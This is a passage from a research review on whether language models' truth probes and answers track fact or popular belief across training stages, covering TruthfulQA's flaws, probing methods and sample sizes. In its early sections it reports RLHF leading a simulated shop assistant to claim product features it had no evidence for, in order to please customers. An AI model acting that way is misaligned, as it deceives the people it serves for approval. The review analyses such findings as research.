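The measure of truthfulness was accuracy on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which each had four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This figure appears to be relative, so a drop from 40% to 30% would count as 25%.

Most of the fall occurred during SFT, before the model was rewarded for approval. In SFT the model only imitated responses that people had preferred, so human approval had some influence, but indirectly. The result therefore gives little support to the premise about approval. It may not even show that the model had learned human errors, because SFT on correct answers can also reduce accuracy. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the correct answers to factual questions, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks without retrieved documents fell from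 32.1% to 24.8%.

Two other results from Li and colleagues suggest that preference training may have changed how the models reply. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers attribute this to a tendency to agree with users. The models also got better at recognising immoral actions, missing about 40% of them after preference training, down from 56.8%. But "yes" was the biased answer in the first test and the correct answer in the second, since every action was wrong. If the models became more likely to say "yes", that would explain both changes without any change in what they represent about people or morality.

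Later results on RLHF are mixed. Wei and colleagues included RLHF in their comparison. Without retrieved documents, average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7% in the Llama model and barely changed in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (22.7% to 21.8%). With documents, it rose by 5.2 points in Llama and 3.2 points in Qwen. The benchmarks consist of general factual questions, so these results don't measure how RLHF affects popular misconceptions specifically.

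A stronger effect appears when raters can't see the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of features. For the cheapest product, the table marked the feature the customer wanted, such as 5G support, as present, marked it as absent, or left it out. Each of 1,200 scenarios had all three versions, giving 3,600 in total. The study compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

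| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three conditions, the assistant claimed that the phone had the feature 40% of the time before RLHF and 83% afterwards. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF. This is good evidence that approval can reward falsehoods that raters cannot detect. But the customers had no prior belief about the phone's features, and the assistant told them what they hoped to hear. The reward therefore separated the facts from rater approval, but popular belief played no part.

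Liang and colleagues argue that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". They support this with a Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it believes:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability p that the model gives to a statement and its claim y about that statement, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is near 0 if y closely follows p and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It is also near 0 for a model that consistently calls likely statements false and unlikely ones true, so the sign of r is needed to tell these cases apart. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285, and the model asserted many more statements to which it gave a low probability.

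We would expect this pattern if RLHF changed how the model used its information but left the information largely intact. Another hint of this in the table is that, after RLHF, the assistant was still 30 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when it was present than when it was absent, so the facts still had some influence on its answers.

### Answers after outcome training

*TruthRL* comes closer to the full comparison because Wei and colleagues applied SFT, RLHF and two kinds of outcome reward to the same starting models. One reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other is the same except that it gives 0 for admitting uncertainty.

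Suppose a model guesses correctly with probability p. Under both rewards, a guess scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. The two-level reward gives "I don't know" a score of −1, so guessing is at least as good however small p is. With the three-level reward, "I don't know" scores 0, and guessing is better only if p is above one half.

The training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the two-level reward gives both −1, so both get an advantage of 0. The three-level reward gives them −1 and 0, which become advantages of −1 and +1, so the model learns to abstain.

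The following averages are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the four benchmarks without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
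| Two-level outcome reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-level outcome reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Outcome training with the two-level reward produced the most correct answers, as the argument predicts. But the model had mostly stopped abstaining. It gave more wrong answers than with prompting alone and was no more reliable when it did answer. The three-level reward produced slightly fewer correct answers than prompting and far fewer wrong ones. Qwen showed the same pattern. Its answers were correct 27% of the time with prompting, 29% with the two-level reward and 59% with the three-level reward.

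On this measure, the difference between the two outcome rewards is therefore larger than the difference between RLHF and the two-level reward, so the label "outcome training" is not specific enough to predict what happens to truthfulness. The experiment also started from chat models that had already been through post-training, so it cannot show what each reward would do to a base model. A model that learns when to abstain may have learned something about its own uncertainty without any change in the balance between truth and popular belief.

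### Why answers cannot show which feature dominates

Two models can give the same answers even if different features dominate inside them. In the toy example below, each activation lists the truth signal and then the belief signal. Model A's later layers calculate 4 × truth + belief, and model B's calculate truth + 2 × belief. A positive result means "true".

| Statement | Model A activation | Result | Model B activation | Result |
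|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, believed | (1, 3) | 7 | (3, 1) | 5 |
| True, disbelieved | (1, −3) | 1 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| False, believed | (−1, 3) | −1 | (−3, 1) | −1 |
| False, disbelieved | (−1, −3) | −7 | (−3, −1) | −5 |

Both models answer every question correctly and would get the same score on TruthfulQA. But model A has the activations of the belief-heavy model in the first toy example, whose probe labelled the sugar claim as true, while model B has the activations of the truth-heavy model. Model A still answers correctly because its later layers give more weight to its weak truth signal.

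The Bullshit Index has the same problem, although Liang and colleagues call p the model's internal belief. They obtained p by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first response token, which is also an output. RLHF can change that probability directly, just as it changes the sales pitch. Comparing p with the pitch shows that the model answers inconsistently in different settings, but not which feature produced either answer.

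Probing the same checkpoints would help separate the explanations. If preference training changes only how later layers weight the features, the truth-belief difference at the probed layer should stay about the same while the answers to divergent questions get worse. If it changes the features at that layer, the difference should change too.

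## Statements on which fact and popular belief differ

A statement used to separate truth from popular belief needs a settled answer, a measured level of belief, and a control on the same topic, in similar words, on which fact and belief agree. The claim that sugar makes children hyperactive meets the first two requirements, but without a control, a low score for it might only mean that the probe gives low scores to sentences about children. The model must also know the fact. No existing collection of statements appears to meet all these requirements.

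### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They began with questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

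This selection affects comparisons between checkpoints. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28 on the untested questions and about 0.14 on the filtered ones (the second figure is calculated from the published averages). GPT-J, which was not used in the filtering, scored 0.29 and about 0.24. If researchers choose statements because a base model fails on them, some of the failures will be due to chance in phrasing or sampling, and later checkpoints will seem to improve even if training has changed nothing of interest.

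A bigger problem is that nobody measured how many people hold the misconceptions. The human figures come from two outside researchers who checked the benchmark, so they measure the quality of its answer key rather than public opinion. One researcher compared a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions, with internet access and about two minutes for each, and gave false answers to 6%. Some of the benchmark's false answers also come from superstition or fiction. Few adults believe that the right defence against a vampire is to invite him in and stake him, so a model that gives this answer reflects its training text rather than popular belief.

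The multiple-choice version had a separate fault. Each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. On a question about breaking a mirror, for example, if three options are versions of bad luck and the fourth is broken glass, a test-taker can find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that such simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. Lin's team responded with a binary version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer. They chose the wrong answers by hand to express the misconception in a similar format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the binary version, so the models had probably not gained much from the extra options.

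In the binary version, an answer's wording is still a clue to whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the version's 790 answer pairs, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, as expected when the natural reply to a misconception is "No".

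A language model fine-tuned to choose from the answer options alone does better, reaching 83% on the binary version in an experiment from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which Namjoo and colleagues cite. Some of that accuracy may reflect knowledge rather than style. An option such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is a complete claim, and a model with some medical knowledge can reject it without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its 68.9% is a better estimate of the accuracy possible from wording alone.

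Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the wording pattern until their classifier was close to chance, which left 476 pairs. To test the effect of this, they trained classifiers on the full and cleaned sets and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length. According to *Judging by the Cover*, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one, both below chance. A truth probe trained on TruthfulQA could fail in the same way, and using the cleaned set reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

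Some of the answers in the key are also wrong or out of date. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, point out that the key calls recreational cannabis illegal everywhere in Asia, although Thailand decriminalised it for a time after the benchmark came out. They also estimate that the usual multiple-choice scoring may have marked more than 200 correct answers from a Llama 3.1 model, about a quarter of the test, as wrong. That scoring adds up the log-probabilities of the words in each option, which favours options written in the tone the model tends to use. A researcher who used it to identify the facts a model has learned would wrongly discard many of them.

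### Surveys and outdated science

Opinion surveys measure how many people believe a statement, which TruthfulQA does not. Some are general polls, such as YouGov's, and others cover a single topic. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and language models on 28 statements about autism, and reports how many people agreed with each myth and each true statement. The true statements are especially useful because facts that most people reject are hard to find.

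However, perhaps only a few of the 28 statements qualify. The participants were wrong 36.2% of the time, so most of them did not get the typical statement wrong. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time, so some statements would also fail the requirement that the model knows the fact. And 19.7% of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, which may have made them better informed than the general public.

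Psychology is another source. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) takes its statements from a well-known book of fifty psychological myths, many of which are still widely believed. It found that people did worse than models, the opposite of the autism study's result. The outcome evidently depends on the topic, the models and the sample of people, which is a reason to draw statements from many subjects.

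*Layer of Truth* (2025) pairs each correct answer in a published set of general-knowledge questions with a credible wrong one, because fact-checking datasets such as FEVER lack such pairs. This solves the wording problem but not the measurement problem, since a wrong answer can be credible without anyone believing it.

An abandoned scientific theory, such as geologists' once common view that the continents stayed in place, is useful here only if a current survey shows that the public still accepts it. Most such theories have few believers today, like the historical beliefs in the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues. A prompt could set the date to 1890, but the probe would then measure what a character of that period believed.

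### Models trained to give a character's wrong answers

Another approach is to create the divergence artificially. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared. They did this with eight models on twelve datasets separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Bob's errors follow rules:

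| Dataset | Question | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's largest city |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | it lies east of Greenwich |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | the first name is right |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

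Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could have learned to track either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two often differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. To avoid choosing a layer by its result on Bob's prompts, the researchers used the earliest layer where a probe's above-chance performance on Alice's held-out prompts was within 5% of the best layer's.

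They report the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest. The floor there was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. CCS, the unsupervised method, recovered 54%.

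These results show that a model that has learned to answer falsely can still carry a truth signal, and that a probe can find it from examples on which truth and output agree. They are much weaker evidence about popular belief, because people don't make errors like raising the first digit when they add. The capitals dataset comes closest, since people do mistake large cities for capitals, but the models barely learned Bob's rule on it. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, a gap too small for the share recovered to be meaningful (it was −0.93 for logistic regression).

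The name in the prompt also switches the model between two ways of answering, while a popular misconception comes with no such cue. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always rely on something other than truth that differs from it only on questions people can't check. Their experiment does not cover that case, which is the one a human-belief feature would present.

Quirky models could still serve as a control for the method. Researchers could train a model so that Bob gives the majority answer from a survey, then check whether their procedure detects this belief signal. If it doesn't, failing to find a human-belief feature in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the feature is absent.

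### Other differences between the groups

Text about a famous misconception usually identifies it as one. TruthfulQA, for example, cites Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions as its source for the question about cracking knuckles. A model that has read such lists may associate the claim with the word "myth", and a probe could detect this association even if the model encoded nothing about joints or arthritis. The autism study may show the same effect, since the models did better than people on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. Obscure misconceptions are a cleaner test, provided the model knows the facts.

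Leaked test items are a particular problem when comparing checkpoints, because later checkpoints have had more chances to learn them. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues attribute the high scores of recent models partly to its inclusion in training data. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* acknowledges that developers may use the benchmark, or questions inspired by it, as a target during post-training, and reports that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. That gap may reflect both a real gain in truthfulness and practice on the test. Neither source measured exposure at each checkpoint, but newly written statements allow a rough check. If the truth-belief difference rose by 0.20 on TruthfulQA items and by 0.05 on new statements of the same kind, most of the rise on TruthfulQA would probably be due to familiarity with its items.

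Plausibility is harder to control for. People often believe a falsehood because it sounds right. For example, the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive fits what parents see at parties where there is cake. True statements that people reject tend to sound odd. A probe might respond to this difference in plausibility, which researchers can estimate from the probability that the base model assigns to each sentence. They can then match the groups on this probability or add it to the regression. But popular belief can itself make a sentence more probable, so a strict correction may remove part of the signal under study. It is sensible to report the truth-belief difference with and without the correction.

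The quickest way to produce a true but disbelieved statement is to negate a popular falsehood, as in "Sugar does not make children hyperactive." If all the divergent statements were written this way, the true ones would all be negated and the false ones would not. This can bias the result in either direction. A probe that has learned the wording pattern in TruthfulQA would favour the negated sentence and seem to track truth. A probe from an early layer may have learned the phrasing-dependent direction, which is reversed on negated sentences, and would seem to track popular belief.

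A claim about what people believe also has to specify a population and a date. The sugar poll covered only US adults in 2024. The model's training text comes from many countries and decades, and the raters who shaped the model during RLHF may be unlike any national sample. The raters' beliefs matter most for a study of preference training, so ideally they would answer the same survey.

### How many statements are enough

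Suppose a researcher pairs each believed falsehood with the corresponding disbelieved truth, and a probe gives the truth the higher score in 60% of N pairs. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / N)

For an observed rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 percentage points with 100 pairs and 4.8 with 400. With 100 pairs, the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which barely excludes an even split. With 50 pairs, the number of beliefs in the YouGov poll, the margin is 13.6 points and the result could easily be chance.

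Rewording a misconception adds less information than including a new one. For example, a set of 400 pairs might contain 100 misconceptions in four wordings each. If the results for different wordings of the same misconception have a correlation of 0.7, the set gives only as much precision as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) ≈ 129 independent pairs, and the margin of error is about 8.5 points.

Comparing checkpoints on the same pairs makes much better use of a small set. Say the probe sides with fact on 60% of pairs in the base model and on 70% in a later checkpoint. If each checkpoint had its own set of pairs, both sampling errors would enter the difference. If the pairs are the same, only those on which the verdict changes contribute. Suppose 15% switch from belief to fact and 5% switch the other way. The margin for the 10-point difference is then

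1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.10²) / N)

| | 100 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs for each checkpoint | ±13.1 points | ±6.6 points |
| Same pairs for both checkpoints | ±8.5 points | ±4.3 points |

With 100 pairs, the change is distinguishable from zero only in the matched comparison. McNemar's test, which *Judging by the Cover* uses to compare its classifiers, also compares matched pairs. It uses only the 20 pairs that switched, which split 15 to 5. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

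Using the same pairs also cancels out wording effects that are equal at both checkpoints. It does not correct for leaked items, because their effect grows during training.

### Building a balanced set

A researcher could build the set as follows:

1. Collect candidate misconceptions from polls, books and benchmarks, including obscure ones. Have two people check each fact against current evidence and record the date.
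2. Write each misconception and the corresponding truth as a pair of statements of equal length, without negation words. Write a control pair on the same topic on which fact and belief should agree.
3. Put the exact wording of every statement to a sample of the relevant population, with "don't know" as an option. Keep a divergent pair only if a clear majority, say 65%, takes the false side, and a control pair only if a similar majority takes the true side. Record the percentages, which can replace the yes-or-no variable H in the regression.
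4. Ask every checkpoint about the underlying evidence, and keep a topic only if all of them know it. Otherwise each checkpoint would face a different test.
5. Train a classifier on surface features alone and compare the sentence probabilities of the four groups. Rewrite or remove statements until the classifier is near chance.
6. Search the training data for the statements where developers have released it, and keep the set private until the experiment is over.
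7. Decide the number of topics in advance, and keep all four statements on a topic together whenever the data are split.

Screening can eliminate many candidate topics. If half fail the survey and a fifth of the rest fail the knowledge test, getting 400 usable topics requires 1,000 candidates.

For sugar, the four statements could be:

| Group | Statement | Evidence about belief |
|---|---|---|
| True, believed | "Sugar makes children more prone to tooth decay" | still to be surveyed |
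| False, disbelieved | "Sugar leaves children equally prone to tooth decay" | still to be surveyed |
| False, believed | "Sugar makes children more prone to hyperactivity" | 75% of US adults accepted a similar claim |
| True, disbelieved | "Sugar leaves children equally prone to hyperactivity" | inferred from the same poll |

"Makes more" and "leaves equally" each occur in one true and one false statement, so the wording is balanced for truth. But "makes more" is the believed version both times, so a probe that simply gave "makes more" higher scores would appear to track popular belief.

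The ideal remedy would be topics on which people wrongly deny a real effect, but these are scarce because most popular myths claim an effect that doesn't exist. Controls with the opposite wording are easier to find. The myth that shaving thickens hair, which few people believed in the AXA Health survey, could supply one. If a new survey confirms that most people reject the myth, "Shaving leaves hair equally thick" is a true and believed statement, and "Shaving makes hair more thick" is a false and disbelieved one.

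Comparing the two kinds of control gives an estimate of the wording effect. Suppose the true control scores 0.90 above the false one when the true statement has "makes more", and 0.70 above it when the true statement has "leaves equally". Then "makes more" adds 0.10 to a score, which is half the difference between 0.90 and 0.70. In the hyperactivity pair, the popular belief has "makes more", so correcting for wording would raise a measured truth-belief difference of +0.05 to +0.15. This assumes that the wording has the same effect on divergent statements as on the controls.

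## Truth probes on base, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models

A researcher can use a balanced set of statements to train a truth probe at each checkpoint and test whether its outputs match fact or popular belief. Published work covers parts of this procedure, mostly on uncontested facts.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Most of this work uses one of two linear probes. One is the difference-in-means probe from the toy examples, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. If θ is the difference between the two class averages and m is the point halfway between them, the probe turns an activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

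p(x) = σ(θ · (x − m)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression has nearly the same form,

p(x) = σ(w · x + b),

but finds the direction w and the offset b by minimising the prediction error on the training statements,

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

Marks and Tegmark describe a case where difference-in-means and logistic regression probes disagree. Suppose that truth moves activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, moves them along (1, 1). True statements then lie at (1, 0) + f × (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, 0) + f × (1, 1), with f ranging from −2 to 2 in both groups. The difference in means is (2, 0), which is the truth axis. Logistic regression finds a multiple of (1, −1), because the topic cancels out along that direction. A true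 statement with f = −2 lies at (−1, −2). The difference-in-means probe scores it −2 and classifies it as false, while the logistic regression probe, using (1, −1), scores it +1 and classifies it as true.

Logistic regression can classify better than the difference in means even when its direction differs from the one in which truth moves the activations. It therefore suits measuring how well truth can be decoded, while the difference in means stays closer to the feature. Marks and Tegmark found that adding or subtracting the difference-in-means direction changed the model's answers more than the alternatives did in seven of eight conditions.

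### From ordinary facts to divergent statements

Researchers first have to choose which activation to probe. Marks and Tegmark chose by using two prompts in which the model had to label a final claim TRUE or FALSE. The claim was that Toronto is in Canada in one prompt and that Chicago is in Canada in the other. They copied one activation at a time from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. As expected, activations over the city name and at the very end of the prompt mattered. Activations over the last word of the claim and the full stop after it also mattered, possibly because the model combined information about the whole sentence there. In Llama 2 13B, they probed the full stop at layer 15 rather than the last word, because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, such as "China".

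Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a less compute-intensive criterion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They chose the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the true and false groups to variance within them. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, which Du and colleagues also chose after swapping activations.

Any criterion for choosing the layer should use only ordinary facts. Choosing the layer with the largest truth-belief difference would bias the results at every checkpoint towards truth.

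The researcher then trains the probe on ordinary facts, ideally with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and uses it to score the divergent statements without further training. The researcher repeats this at each checkpoint with the same statements, layer and prompt format. Format matters because putting plain statements into a chat template shifted the baseline of Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe, although the direction still worked.

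Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint (a refitted probe) or train a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another (a transferred probe). A transferred probe tests whether the old direction still separates the statements.

AUROC is a useful companion to the truth-belief difference because it depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so spreading the scores more widely doesn't change it. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. On divergent statements, an AUROC above 0.5 means that disbelieved truths usually outrank popular falsehoods, and a value below 0.5 means the reverse.

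Training probes on a model with random weights helps check that the probes aren't creating the distinction themselves. Bao and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of probe and statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the real weights.

### Negation and likely text

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that a probe can classify one kind of statement well but fail on negated versions. They rebuilt an earlier study's probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the negated statements.

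If a probe ignored "not", it would label a statement and its negation the same way, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 100 − 82 = 18%. The actual accuracy was between 18% and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training statements.

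One candidate was how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for the negated versions, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about Spanish–English translations, it was 0.95, and −0.89 for the negated versions.

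They also trained a probe on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This probe was accurate on the affirmative translations, where true statements are also the likely ones, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are unlikely. The truth probes generalised better, especially when trained on statements together with their opposites.

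How likely a text is therefore doesn't fully explain what the truth probes detect. Popular belief might still explain it, since people who think that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish what is true from what is "commonly believed". Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture the overlap between accepted beliefs and facts.

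Later results suggest that the failures on negation depended more on the model than on the type of probe. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and on all six in its instruct version. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, so some of the signals may have been weak. Levinstein and Herrmann had also tested only three of their model's 60 layers, all near the end, which may not have been the best layers to probe.

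The 70B instruct model succeeded on one extra topic, but this difference is too small to attribute to post-training, because the smaller models succeeded on the same number of topics before and after post-training.

### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, Meta's instruct model, and an SFT model that the Tülu 3 project trained from the same base. Because Meta's instruct model was not trained from this SFT model, comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

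They trained difference-in-means probes on five of six datasets and tested them on the sixth. For the SFT and instruct models, they compared a probe trained on each model with one transferred from the base model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test statements | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
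| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

On the instruct model, the transferred probe scored between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above the model's own probe, depending on the dataset. Over the six datasets, it averaged 93.2%, against 92.7% for the model's own. A transferred probe can score higher because each test covers a topic missing from the training data, so a closer fit to the other five topics may not help. The three models' truth directions were highly similar, and the base model's direction steered the other two models about as well as their own directions did.

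Results for Mistral 7B were similar, with differences between −0.2 and +4.7 points. Du and colleagues excluded the SFT version of Mistral because its probe accuracy was close to chance, so the evidence about SFT comes only from Llama.

Models with similar truth directions can still have different activations. The base model's probe classified 81% of the city statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the instruct model, so post-training must have moved the activations relative to the probe. Accuracy alone can't show whether the activations for true and false statements moved further apart or only shifted together relative to the threshold. AUROC would help distinguish between these explanations.

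All six datasets consist of simple, uncontested facts. Most people have no opinion about the symbol for astatine, for example, but no popular belief contradicts the right answer. The results therefore suggest that whatever separates true from false on such facts remains after post-training, but they don't show how much of it reflects truth and how much reflects popular belief.

The similarity of the directions limits how much the mixture can have changed, at least if the underlying features did not change. In the first toy example, the truth-heavy direction (6, 2) and the belief-heavy direction (2, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A similarity close to 1 would rule out such a reversal, but not a smaller shift that changes how closely balanced statements are classified.

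### Information in the prompt across OLMo checkpoints

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) covered more stages, using four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Each prompt lists several random pairs of a name and a word, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by distracting words and a question about which word belongs to one of the names. They train a logistic regression probe to predict the correct word from the activation at the end of the question, not to classify statements as true or false.

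The base model answered 194 of 400 questions wrongly. The number of wrong answers fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off.

A separate run started from the Olmo 3 7B base model and used reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 steps, the share of correct answers to prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while no trend was detected in the scores of a refitted probe. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the first and last checkpoints is about 7.9 points, so the decline in correct answers is barely distinguishable from chance on those two checkpoints alone. In another of the study's comparisons across reinforcement-learning steps with a coding reward, the scores of refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. These results are not enough to conclude that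 the information survived intact while the answers got worse.

A probe can be clearly more accurate than the model's answers even when the information it reads is still present in the model's output scores. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model therefore always answers A and is right half the time, although B's score is enough to identify the correct answer every time.

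The experiment concerns information in the prompt, not knowledge of the world. The pairs are random, so facts learned in training don't help and no popular belief competes with the right answer. The experiment is relevant to truth and belief mainly because the largest change came at SFT, as did most of the fall in TruthfulQA accuracy that Li and colleagues measured in other models. A study that compared only a base model with a finished one could easily attribute an effect of SFT to preference or outcome training.

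### A probe for correct arithmetic

The most direct evidence on outcome training comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small student project at Stanford. The project studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7.

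Yeung and Ramaswamy started from an SFT checkpoint and ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct equations. Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. A logistic regression probe on the activation at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer that followed would be correct. On 406 other problems, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.982 (the detailed results give 0.904 and 0.980). A 1.5-billion-weight version of the model reached 0.974 after the same kind of training.

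The improvement depended on where in the text the probe was applied. At phrases such as "this works" within the reasoning, the AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.852. Some random directions reached an AUROC of 0.74, so part of the signal could be found without fitting a probe. Steering the outcome-trained model along the probe's direction affected its accuracy no more than steering it along a random direction.

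The probe predicts whether the model's own solution is correct, which is different from whether a statement is true or popular. Nobody has an opinion about a newly generated equation, so this test can't compare truth with popular belief. The probe is also applied to the end of text the model has just written, where it may pick up signs of success, such as a calculation that arrives at the target. In 490 attempts where the model gave a correct equation first and a wrong one last, the average score of a similar probe fell from 0.856 at the first answer to 0.154 at the last, so it followed the correctness of the current answer.

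The test items also change, because each Countdown checkpoint generates its own solutions, whereas the sentence about sugar and hyperactivity is the same at every checkpoint. The AUROC could rise because the internal signal became clearer, or because the trained model's wrong solutions became easier to recognise. Running both checkpoints on the same set of solutions would separate these explanations. The project also had no base-model measurement, so it cannot show how much of the signal existed before SFT.

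### Misconceptions at more than one stage

No published study appears to have tested truth probes on popular misconceptions at several stages of training. Work on truthfulness across stages has mostly measured outputs. For example, in the simulated shop described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that the association between the facts and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

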